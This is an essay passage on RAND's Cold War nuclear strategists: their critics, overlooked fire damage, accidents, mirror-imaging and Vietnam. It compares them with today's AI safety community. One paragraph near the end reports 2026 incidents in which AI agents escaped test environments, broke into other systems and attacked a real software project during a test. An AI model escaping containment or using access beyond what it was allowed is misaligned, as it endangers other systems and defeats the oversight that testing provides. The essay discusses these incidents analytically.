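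Access to secrets could also make insiders stop listening to outsiders. In his memoir *Secrets*, Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, describes warning Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger became national security adviser. Ellsberg told him that after a few weeks of reading the most secret reports, he would think everyone without access was a fool. Later he would find it hard to learn anything from them, because he would always be wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg thought this happened to insiders even though they had good reason to distrust the secret reports.

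Secret official estimates often deserved distrust. In the late 1950s politicians and journalists relied on them to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead, but the photographs were secret too, so the public could examine neither the estimates nor the evidence against them.

The government could also take a clearance away. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission listed that opposition among its charges against him. The next year it withdrew his clearance, citing his character and associations instead. He was as good a physicist as before, but he could no longer advise the government on nuclear weapons. Other scientists may still have feared that their opinions could lose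 them their clearances.

Clearances also excluded people for reasons unrelated to their arguments. Hurlburt and colleagues note that gay people and other sexual minorities were still refused clearances into the 2000s, although a 1995 executive order had forbidden refusing one solely because of sexual orientation.

### What the critics charged

Three critics in the 1960s made the most serious case against the strategists. Blackett was the hardest to dismiss because he had helped invent the methods that RAND built on. In a 1961 article in *Encounter*, he argued that the new strategists were misusing science. Wartime operational research had worked because scientists had data on ongoing battles, but nobody had data on a nuclear war. He thought the strategists greatly overestimated Soviet leaders' willingness to gamble, and so demanded larger forces than deterrence needed.

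Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who had written on game theory, objected in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) to assigning probabilities to events that have never happened. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. A policy's expected death toll is 100,000 if it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of war and a million if the chance is 1 in 100. The policy may look wise at the lower figure and reckless at the higher one, and there is no record of past nuclear wars from which to estimate the chance. Rapoport also argued that strategic thinking takes a country's goals as given and asks only how to reach them. Someone who believes that certain acts are forbidden can't express that belief as one more harm to be weighed.

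The political scientist Philip Green made the broadest attack on the strategists. He set out his arguments in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, a 1964 article in the magazine *Dissent*, and developed them two years later in a book, *Deadly Logic*. He thought the choice among strategies, including disarmament, depended partly on what kind of world a person wanted. In his view, the strategists presented one choice as a scientific finding, which made anyone who disagreed seem biased or ignorant.

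Turning to the science, he found that Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* put the deaths from a likely attack at anything between 2 million and 90 million and gave almost no sources. Secrecy did not excuse the omission, because Green had read the RAND report behind the book and found no sources there either. Kahn also conceded that his team had not looked at how the effects of an attack would interact.

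Green's criticism of Thomas Schelling was subtler. Schelling had asked pairs of volunteers to each divide $100 into two piles without consulting each other. They received the money only if their divisions matched, and most chose 50-50. He inferred that hostile governments might also settle, without negotiating, on obvious limits such as not using nuclear weapons at all. Green replied that the volunteers shared a culture and had no real quarrel, so the experiment assumed what Schelling needed to prove. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had created something like hostility between his players, and his results counted against Schelling's inference.

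### How the strategists replied

The strategists and their allies often replied by questioning the critics' qualifications or temperament. In 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* warned that "when emotionalism dominates, the context becomes hopelessly twisted". That year Wohlstetter complained about the scientists at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from East and West discussed disarmament. He said that "not one to my knowledge had done any empirical study" of how forces would operate in a nuclear war. Green replied that using a computer didn't make Kahn's work any more empirical than the opinions of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. This was fair to Kahn but less fair to Wohlstetter, whose basing study used real figures for the range, cost and vulnerability of aircraft.

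Robert Levine, a RAND economist, tried to be more even-handed in a book that sorted the participants in the arms debate into schools. He put Russell, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm and the writer Paul Goodman in an "anti-war" school that wanted immediate unilateral disarmament. A former White House staff member who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books thought Levine had not achieved the dispassionate comparison he intended.

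Scientists could be just as exclusive. Solly Zuckerman, who had been the British government's chief scientific adviser, reserved the word "expert" for himself and a few other scientists who knew the "hard nuclear realities". The historian Gregg Herken protested in The New York Review of Books that this definition excluded Brodie and all of RAND's strategists.

The most careful defense came from Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who had recently run the British Foreign Office's research unit on arms control. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968), Bull considered some of the attacks too scurrilous to answer but granted that others raised important issues. According to Military Strategy Magazine, he saw much of the hostility as anxiety that strategy was immoral as well as inaccurate and fantastical. Bull argued that strategists were no less sensitive to moral questions than other people,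 and that a person can study how force works without approving of its use. This is a sound answer to anyone who called the strategists wicked, but it doesn't address Cohn's later point that decent people could work in the field for years without the moral question coming up.

The charge that strategists assumed too much rationality went largely unanswered, because the better strategists agreed with it. Bull joked in 1961 that the "strategic man" of their theories turned out on closer acquaintance to be "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety". Brodie, who had once held up economics as the model for strategy, went further in *War and Politics* (1973). He complained that economists tended to be impatient with political considerations that got in the way of their calculations, and that they knew little diplomatic or military history and rarely noticed the lack.

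Brodie had made the mistake he blamed his colleagues for. A 1967 essay in The New York Review of Books pointed to a footnote in which he suggested that "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" earlier in the Vietnam War might have gone far toward defeating the Viet Cong. The reviewer could hardly believe he was serious. So training in history didn't guarantee political sense. Brodie's criticism is still valuable, because he knew the work from the inside and had no interest in discrediting it.

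The strategists could partly answer the charge of false science by pointing to the basing study, which had held up under unfavorable assumptions. Later events also gave Schelling's conclusion some support. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, which is much the kind of unspoken limit he had in mind, though his experiment with $100 was never good evidence for it. Kahn's casualty figures had no comparable support.

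Green overstated his remaining charge, that the expertise came with a political position attached. He claimed that no other prominent strategist had objected to Kahn's wish for an American first-strike capability, but Schelling had argued in 1958 that weapons able to destroy the other side's missiles made war more likely. Green even quotes another strategist, Oskar Morgenstern, who held that the United States would benefit if the Soviet Union had a retaliatory force that nobody could destroy. Although the strategists disagreed about a great deal, hardly any of them doubted that the country should rely on nuclear deterrence, and Green was right that none of their calculations had established this.

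Betts makes the best case for the experts when he argues that decisions on force and the defense budget will be irresponsible if nobody outside the military understands the subject. He is right that critics need this knowledge too, but Green had already noticed that it could weaken their arguments. J. David Singer, a political scientist sympathetic to disarmament, used the deterrence theorists' reasoning to expose contradictions in their theory. Green thought that when Singer applied the same reasoning to disarmament, he made a better case against the reasonable proposals than for them. Cohn described the same problem more than twenty years later.

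### The AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues made the most direct attempt to describe the AI field in similar terms, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied the field's epistemic culture, meaning its shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge, by looking at web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, a community formed around Effective Altruism and the study of human extinction, and its recruiting and research reinforce each other. Its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations.

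The mechanism is plausible, and much of it resembles RAND's scouting system. But the four settings are all inside the community, so the study can't show how much its members learn from outsiders. Explaining how people came to hold a belief also doesn't show that the belief is false. Defenders of the field can point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their names in mainstream machine learning, signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that people outside one small movement take the danger seriously, but they are little evidence of how the movement treats people who don't.

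Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 6,442 papers from twelve leading AI conferences. They compared researchers on AI safety with researchers on AI ethics, who work mainly on present harms such as biased decisions. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. If people chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50 percent for groups of equal size and 68 percent if one group were four times as large as the other. Their other result is more worrying. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between the groups, so much of the exchange could stop if a few researchers changed jobs.

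Both sides contribute to this gap, but the way people define safety can widen it. Balint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers for *AI safety for everyone* (2025) and found a great deal of work on ordinary problems such as reliability and robustness. They warned that presenting safety mainly as preventing human extinction may put off researchers who would otherwise contribute.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts comes closest to Cohn's subject. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the AI safety community's term for the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the community's concepts. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, as a safety researcher will naturally conclude. But people who learn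 a community's terms may also absorb its assumptions, as Cohn's experience suggests. Or people who already worry may read more about the subject. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, but a course could, by asking students for their views before they learn the terms and again a year after they finish.

AI strategists face fewer official secrets than RAND's analysts did, but the frontier AI companies keep secrets of their own. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not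 to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

In one respect these agreements went further than a security clearance, which forbids people to reveal secrets but not to criticize the government. They could silence the former employees whom an outside strategist most needs to hear from. Even if those people are released from their promises, a strategist outside the companies still has to judge many claims about what the newest systems can do by the reputation of the people making the claims, as Cohn did with the shoe factories.

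The AI community's record with critics is mixed. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study risks of human extinction, published a critique of their own field's methods. They said they had lost friends and mentors over it, partly because of disagreements about whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. The next year Effective Altruism organizations offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. The prizes rewarded critics who were willing to enter a contest on the movement's own forum.

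Cohn found that nuclear strategists could discuss good and bad nuclear weapons but not whether to have any. People in AI safety do debate their field's most basic question: well-known figures argue publicly for halting the development of more powerful systems, and others in the field argue back. Some of the sharpest opponents also talk to each other. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, joined several of the people behind *AI 2027* to write down what they agreed on, which Wohlstetter and Green seem never to have tried.

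## What the strategists' analysis left out

Green and the other critics of the 1960s attacked what the strategists had written. Historians who have since read the declassified papers have found several subjects that the strategists or the war planners barely considered. Official damage calculations ignored the fires that nuclear weapons start. Theorists of deterrence knew little about accidents, false alarms or the actual war plans. American forecasters assumed that Soviet planners thought as they did, and officials tried out ideas developed for a nuclear standoff in the very different war in Vietnam. Only some of these failures came from how the strategists were trained, and a better course would correct only those.

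### Fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings with a blast wave (a sudden rise in air pressure) and with heat that sets them on fire. Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), tried to explain why American war plans counted blast damage but left out fire damage for more than half a century. Her opening example is a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, reports her conclusion that the blast would wreck the Pentagon and nearby buildings, but that within tens of minutes a single fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles.

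Eden wrote that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times as far as blast damage, a range that also appears in a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency. Since area grows with the square of the radius, fire would cover between four and 25 times as much ground. Her "very conservative" estimate, that fire doubles the damage, implies a radius only about 1.4 times as large. Even a modest figure would change a war plan. Suppose a city covers 100 square miles and one weapon's blast destroys everything within two miles, or about 12.5 square miles. Ignoring overlaps, a planner needs eight weapons. If fire destroys everything within four miles, or about 50 square miles, two are enough. A planner who counted only blast would order six weapons too many and underestimate how many people each one would kill.

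Eden's explanation is about organizations. Before the Second World War, American airmen had adopted a doctrine of precision bombing, which made them ask whether a bomb would knock down a particular factory. Wartime analysts learned to answer that question, and by the early 1950s Air Force intelligence had given each type of structure a "vulnerability number" for blast but none for fire. Before a Nevada test in March 1953, the testers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so they could measure the blast better. Weick (2005), in a review of the book also titled *Whole World on Fire*, calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Officials judged fire too unpredictable to study and spent the research money on blast, so fire stayed unpredictable.

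Some people at the top knew about the fires. In their 1952 RAND study of hydrogen bombs, Brodie, Hitch and Plesset warned that a five-megaton bomb would probably cause a firestorm out to four miles, though Burr finds that RAND's work as a whole tended to reinforce the emphasis on blast. In 1960 a staff led by the Air Force wrote the first joint nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that it ignored fire and that the damage at Hiroshima would not have met its standard for a destroyed target. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, and Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, also complained. The planning staff replied in a 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur."

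Harold Brode, the RAND physicist who had helped the Greifingers find jobs there, came closest to changing the method. He had spent the first decades of his career on blast. By the 1980s, working for another contractor, he argued that a mass fire creates its own winds and so depends much less on the weather than planners thought. He expressed his results in vulnerability numbers so that planners could use them without changing their procedures. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, stopped the work. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden, meaning that it only added to the damage to the enemy, so nobody needed to measure it.

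Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had studied targeting since 1980, rejected most of this in another review of *Whole World on Fire*, published in Physics Today (Zimmerman 2005). He accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only "government at work as usual." He also thought she had exaggerated the role of fire by choosing an explosion at ground level, which weakens the blast. His best point was that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably until the 1980s, so planners had used the one effect they could predict.

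The first two objections fail. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that the weapon she describes explodes 1,500 feet up and that she argues at length against explanations from organizational interest. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, supported her, though he admitted to having an interest, since the book relies on his research. The point about calculation is harder to dismiss. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, conceded that she had treated the science as settled while it was still disputed, and that the physicists she trusted might turn out to be wrong. Fire modelers have since concentrated on forests and countryside. Daniel (2025), in *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the National Academies still find urban fire "poorly characterized." But a planner who doesn't know how far the fire will spread can use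 a range, whereas leaving fire out amounts to estimating zero, which everybody knew was wrong. Zimmerman also wrote that every weapon was precious until the 1970s, which would have been a reason to count all of each weapon's effects.

Eden may have been too quick to dismiss self-interest. In 1957 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission reported that the Pentagon had suppressed a study of these neglected effects and destroyed every copy. The study had found that smaller weapons would be enough. Admiral Roy Johnson, Colley's predecessor in the early 1960s, said that overkill gave Strategic Air Command prestige and a bigger budget. Habit better explains why analysts never studied fire, but self-interest may explain why their commanders were content with that. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the early 1990s, when the staff still refused even though the arsenal was shrinking.

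Training did more to perpetuate the omission of fire than to cause it. Brode recalled that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock had helped create the targeting method, but that no comparable experts on fire had. Newcomers who later learned the method correctly learned to leave out fire without ever deciding to.

### Accidents, false alarms and the real war plans

Safe operation in peacetime was the first of Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The Defense Department's official list has 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of these accidents, considers that number arbitrary (Drollette 2023, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*). Sixteen of the 32 could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the bombs were incomplete or had no nuclear material in them. But the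 list omits a fire at Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961, when a fighter dropped its fuel tanks on the runway and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's conventional explosives could detonate. The American and British governments both denied the fire had happened.

Schlosser obtained a Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. According to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), he also found a 1970 report for Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety engineering of the weapons, that counted at least 1,200 weapons in "significant" incidents between 1950 and March 1968. The figures don't contradict each other, because one counts events and the other counts weapons. Neither is a total of near-disasters, since Schlosser calls many of the 1,000 events mundane.

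The closest call on American soil came on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. According to National Security Archive (2022), which draws on Sandia's reports, one bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, and only a switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion. Schlosser says other switches of the same design later proved defective.

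RAND's strategists did recognize the danger in general. Iklé's 1958 RAND memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed locks on the weapons and sensors that would keep a warhead from firing without authorization. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling worried about wars that begin with an accident, a false alarm or deliberate mischief. His remedy was a force that could survive an attack, because a president who knows his weapons will survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real. This is probably the best practical argument for second-strike capability.

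But neither man could have said how often such things happened. When Schlosser showed the list of 1,000 incidents to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, Sandia's leading safety engineers during the Cold War, they had never seen it and had not heard of many of the events. An economist in Santa Monica was unlikely to know more. Secrecy between offices and the services' dislike of bad news explain this gap better than training does. Sandia's engineers once proposed a device, which they called a "goofproofer," that would keep a weapon from arming unless it sensed the conditions of a real flight. Air Force officers answered that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 a Sandia vice president asked for seven weapon systems to be repaired or retired, and the response was mostly delay.

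Warning systems also failed. On November 9, 1979, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles flying toward North America. An official woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious."

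In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the archives to compare two theories of accidents. According to one theory, a well-designed organization can prevent serious accidents, as aircraft carrier crews mostly do. According to the other, accidents are rare but inevitable in any complicated and hazardous system. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one of Sagan's cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the alert began, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The base fitted the other test missiles there with nuclear warheads, then launched the Atlas anyway during the crisis. If Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads, it could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

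Sagan's cases show that organizations do dangerous things their leaders don't know about, which rational deterrence theory leaves out. They don't show that deterrence fails, so a reviewer for *Sociological Forum* went too far in writing that his stories had driven a stake through the heart of the theory. None of the accidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war. Schlosser credits the weapon designers, military discipline and a fair amount of luck for that, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

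The war plans differed from the theory as much as the accidents did. Schelling and Kaufmann discussed limited attacks, signals and pauses for bargaining. Burr (2007), in *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories*, describes the first SIOP, a plan to launch everything. It had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. It offered 16 options, but these depended on how much warning there was, and the last allowed 28 hours to launch every available weapon. The expected radiation exceeded the limits the Joint Chiefs of Staff had set themselves.

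Some of the excess came from a rule that seems prudent. The high command wanted at least a 75 percent chance of getting a weapon to each target, and the planners reached an average of 85 percent. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of arriving, sending two gives an 84 percent chance that at least one arrives, and sending three gives almost 94 percent. Two weapons therefore meet the 75 percent minimum, but a planner who insists on 85 percent needs a third, which is 50 percent more weapons to meet a requirement only 10 points higher.

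In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg drafted one of the first Pentagon memoranda that pressed the commanders for more selective options. The next year, McNamara told NATO ministers in Athens that the United States would aim at Soviet forces and try to spare cities. The revised plan of August 1962 gave the president more choices, but the overkill remained. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) covers the period under Richard Nixon, the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options. Those options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. For almost two decades after Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, a president could not have fought the kind of limited nuclear war that the strategists were analyzing. The few strategists with access to the plans noticed this quickly, so the remedy was to give strategists access rather than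 to improve the theory.

### The Soviet planner as an American

In 1955 American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. In 1957 they forecast that it would have 1,000 long-range missiles by the middle of 1961, which was the basis for the supposed missile gap. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* attributes both mistakes to mirror-imaging. Where the analysts lacked evidence, they assumed the Soviet Union would use its factories as the United States would.

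James Schlesinger, who worked at RAND from 1963 to 1969, explained why the real Soviet force was so much smaller. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer 2024) traces his reasoning through his RAND papers. Americans remembered Pearl Harbor and feared a surprise attack from across an ocean, while Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and feared another attack through Europe. The Soviet army controlled the missiles at first and wanted them for use in Europe. A separate air defense service was so influential that the Soviet Union spent more on air defense than on long-range offensive forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. Schlesinger concluded that an opponent's response depends more on its own organizations than on "the logic of the situation."

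He built on the work of RAND's own specialists. Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall had studied Soviet military spending for many years, and Leites, the expert on Soviet politics, had been there since 1947. For more than a decade, the knowledge that could have corrected the forecasts was partly available in the building, but many analysts had no reason to consult it. Someone trained to look for the enemy's best move, as in the basing study, can work without knowing anything about the enemy except his weapons. This is a sound way to test whether one's own bombers are vulnerable, because it is prudent to prepare for the worst, but a poor way to forecast what the other side will build. Economists who moved from the first question to the second had little in their training to warn them of this.

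Two works of the late 1970s turned this complaint into a general criticism. Jack Snyder argued in a 1977 RAND report on Soviet strategic culture that Soviet leaders might not cooperate with an American plan for limited nuclear strikes, because their military tradition put little value on mutual restraint. Booth (1979), in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*, found cultural distortions throughout the subject, from threat assessment to the theory itself. Snyder's report is also evidence in RAND's favor, since RAND published it.

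Balzer makes Schlesinger's case against McNamara look more complete than it is. McNamara said in 1965 that the Soviets had given up on matching American numbers, and he held American forces level in the hope that they would do the same. By 1975 the Soviets had 1,572 land-based long-range missiles against an American ceiling of 1,054, and 815 on submarines against 656. McNamara was wrong about their intentions. But in interviews after the Cold War, Soviet generals said they had consistently feared an American first strike, and so had wanted the option of striking first themselves. This supports McNamara's belief that each side reacted to the other. It also counts against Schlesinger's remedy of more accurate missiles that could destroy Soviet ones. Balzer, who also wrote the Strategy Bridge essay, draws on the record to recommend a competitive policy toward China and Russia, so he has a reason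 to prefer Schlesinger.

Knowing an adversary's habits doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In September 1962, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never taken such a risk abroad, but the missiles were already on their way. Specialists in past behavior can miss a change that a game theorist would at least have considered, because the game theorist asks only what the other side might gain.

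### Vietnam

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished deterring an enemy from compelling one. Compelling an enemy means hurting him a little and threatening to hurt him more until he complies. This works only if he believes the pain will grow if he refuses and stop if he gives in. Schelling thought compelling was harder than deterring, because a deterred enemy can pretend he never meant to attack, whereas a compelled one must give way in public.

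The bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to the autumn of 1968 looks like an application of this idea. The targets moved north in stages, and pauses gave Hanoi chances to negotiate. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who drafted much of the policy, was a friend of Schelling's from Harvard. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* describes McNaughton asking Schelling in 1964 what the bombing should make Hanoi do, and how Washington would know that Hanoi had done it. They talked for more than an hour without finding a good answer. The bombing went on for more than three and a half years, although Schelling had advised that it last no more than a few weeks, because if it had not worked by then, it never would.

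The theory gave planners no way to work out how much an enemy valued victory, as an invented example shows. Suppose Hanoi values a united Vietnam at 100, expects a 60 percent chance of winning if it fights for another 20 months, and loses 2 for every month of bombing. Its expected gain from fighting on is 60 and its loss is 40, so it fights. An American planner who guesses that Hanoi values victory at 50 calculates a gain of 30 against the same loss, and expects it to give in. His arithmetic is correct, but his prediction is wrong because his guess was too low. Planners could learn the right number only from people who understood the Vietnamese communists, and hardly any of those people were advising them.

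Cost-effectiveness measures failed in a different way, because officials did not change course even when some of the measures were right. The CIA estimated that the United States spent $6.60 for each dollar of damage it did to North Vietnam in 1965, and $9.60 in 1966. In the summer of 1966, a group of scientists organized with Kistiakowsky's help concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. McNamara's doubts grew, but the bombing continued.

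The body count was a worse measure. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so headquarters judged units partly by the number of enemy dead they reported. Officers had strong reasons to inflate the figure and to count dead civilians as soldiers. Even an honest count would have revealed little about whether the plan was working, because about 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year. Alain Enthoven's systems analysts at the Pentagon pointed out in 1967 that the enemy started most of the fights, and so could control its losses by fighting less. More American troops would therefore not wear the enemy down any faster.

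The strategists were more responsible for some decisions than for others. They did not choose the war. President Johnson also had his own reason to escalate slowly, because he feared that China would intervene as it had in Korea. The Joint Chiefs wanted a much heavier attack from the start. Enthoven later argued that his office had little part in running the war, and that the trouble was too little analysis. He had some evidence, such as the study of who started the fights, though his argument was also convenient for him. The theory is partly to blame for making a gradual campaign look like a tested technique when nobody had tried it, least of all against an enemy fighting for national unity.

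RAND's record shows that local knowledge helps only if the people in charge want it. In 1964 two RAND researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, began interviewing prisoners and defectors in South Vietnam, and found that the Viet Cong were highly motivated. Leon Gouré, a Soviet specialist who took over the project, reported from later interviews that bombing was breaking their morale. The Air Force welcomed his findings. Konrad Kellen, who reread the interviews at RAND, concluded the opposite. In October 1969 he and five colleagues, including Ellsberg, publicly called for the United States to withdraw. Most of the six were specialists in the Soviet Union or Asia.

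McNamara explained this omission in his 1995 memoir. During the crises over Berlin and Cuba, President Kennedy could turn to diplomats who knew the Soviet leaders personally, but no senior official knew Southeast Asia nearly as well, partly because the State Department had driven out its best China experts during the anti-communist purges of the 1950s. The omission therefore began before the strategists were trained, and their training made it worse by giving them a method that seemed to work without such experts.

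### What AI strategists may not know

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many AI risk strategists have worked inside a frontier AI company, or how many have taken part in releasing a model. Some well-known strategists have worked at one of these companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Miles Brundage all worked at OpenAI, where Brundage led policy research before leaving in 2024 to work on AI policy independently. But people who move from the companies to policy work have mostly done research, forecasting or policy there. Few seem to have run the systems that customers use, or to have been on duty when something went wrong. A fellow who spends three months writing a policy paper is unlikely to learn how to do these jobs, though a mentor who works at a company may pass on some of that knowledge.

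The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 suggest what such a strategist could miss. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in October that a model had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests, without causing harm. The companies' written safety frameworks describe which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards a model needs before wider use. Someone reading them would expect the main danger to come after release. In these cases the danger arose during testing, much as a routine computer test seems to have made warning screens show 1,400 missiles in 1979.

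The frameworks still have value, just as second-strike capability did after the false alarm. The tests found bad behavior, which is their purpose. But whether a test is safe depends on details frameworks rarely cover, such as what the test computer can connect to, which passwords are stored on it, and who is watching at night. The companies were at least more open than the Air Force, since the public learned of these incidents within months and of the Lakenheath fire only decades later.

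The field has good sources on China but apparently too few people who can use them. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology publishes translations of Chinese documents on AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has translated Chinese writing on AI for years in his newsletter *ChinAI*, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, reports on Chinese safety research. Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI before helping to found the Georgetown center. No one seems to have counted how many AI strategists read Chinese.

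The supply of such people has also shrunk. During the Cold War the American government translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers every day, and scholars could read the translations in libraries. It closed the public version of that service at the end of 2013. The number of American students in China fell from more than 11,000 in the 2018–19 academic year to a few hundred during the pandemic, and has only partly recovered.

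American strategists commonly assume that China's leaders are racing to build artificial general intelligence, as several American companies say they themselves are, but some Chinese evidence suggests otherwise. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aims to spread existing AI through industry and public services, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption in key sectors by 2027. However, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has named artificial general intelligence as its goal. An analyst following Schlesinger would find out which ministries and companies control the chips and the money, what each has done with them so far, and what would make each change course, rather than try to settle from these statements what "China" wants. Most of the documents he would need are in Chinese.

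## Who paid, and what the money changed

The Air Force paid for most of RAND's early work and also bought the bombers and missiles that RAND assessed. Stakeholder funding, meaning research money from a body that gains or loses by the conclusions, gives outsiders a reason to suspect the results. RAND's analysts repeatedly told the Air Force things it did not want to hear, which partly answers that suspicion.

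### The Air Force's money

General Arnold had thought a private company would have a conflict of interest, and by 1948 managers at Douglas Aircraft agreed. They had concluded that housing a research group with so much influence on the Air Force was making it harder to sell aircraft to the Air Force. RAND left Douglas that May and became a nonprofit corporation.

Prasad and Schneider write that the Ford Foundation gave RAND a grant, but Hounshell describes a large interest-free loan and a promise to back RAND's commercial borrowing. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, the arrangement gave the new corporation $1 million in operating capital, and in 1952 Ford enlarged the loan so that RAND could diversify its research. Rowan Gaither, the lawyer who chaired RAND's board, helped plan the foundation's program and became its president in 1953. The foundation later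 paid for university centers in the same field.

In the 1950s, 56 percent of RAND's work was done under Air Force contracts and 7 percent under contracts with other sponsors. RAND chose the other 37 percent itself but funded it from contract profits, so most of that money came from the Air Force too. The Air Force supplied 95 percent of RAND's outside funding at the start and 68 percent in 1959.

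RAND's freedom therefore depended more on the terms of its funding than on the source. Its contract set up a continuing program of research rather than ordering one report at a time. Estefanía Terán Valdez, who directs an organization that studies think tanks, argued on a panel recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) that short-term project grants restrict what an institute can study, even when they come from several independent donors. She drew on a survey answered by 297 think tanks in 95 countries.

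The Air Force still influenced which questions RAND studied first. It ordered RAND's first report, a 324-page study of an artificial satellite, because the Navy had been working on rockets and satellites and the Air Force did not want to fall behind. RAND finished the report in less than a month and correctly concluded that existing technology could put a satellite in orbit.

After 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physics department, and the secrecy rules that came with the money eventually isolated the department from the rest of the building.

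### Bad news for the sponsor

The Air Force once asked RAND to study Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, to show that it was inferior to bombers. RAND found that Polaris was better, which followed from its own reasoning about second-strike capability. In 1959 another RAND study challenged the B-70, a planned bomber that the Air Force badly wanted.

The Air Force froze RAND's budget the same year. Prasad and Schneider presume that the causes were these disputes and budget cuts. The freeze is weak evidence of punishment because the Air Force's own budget shrank between 1955 and 1960, so a frozen RAND budget would have been a growing share of it.

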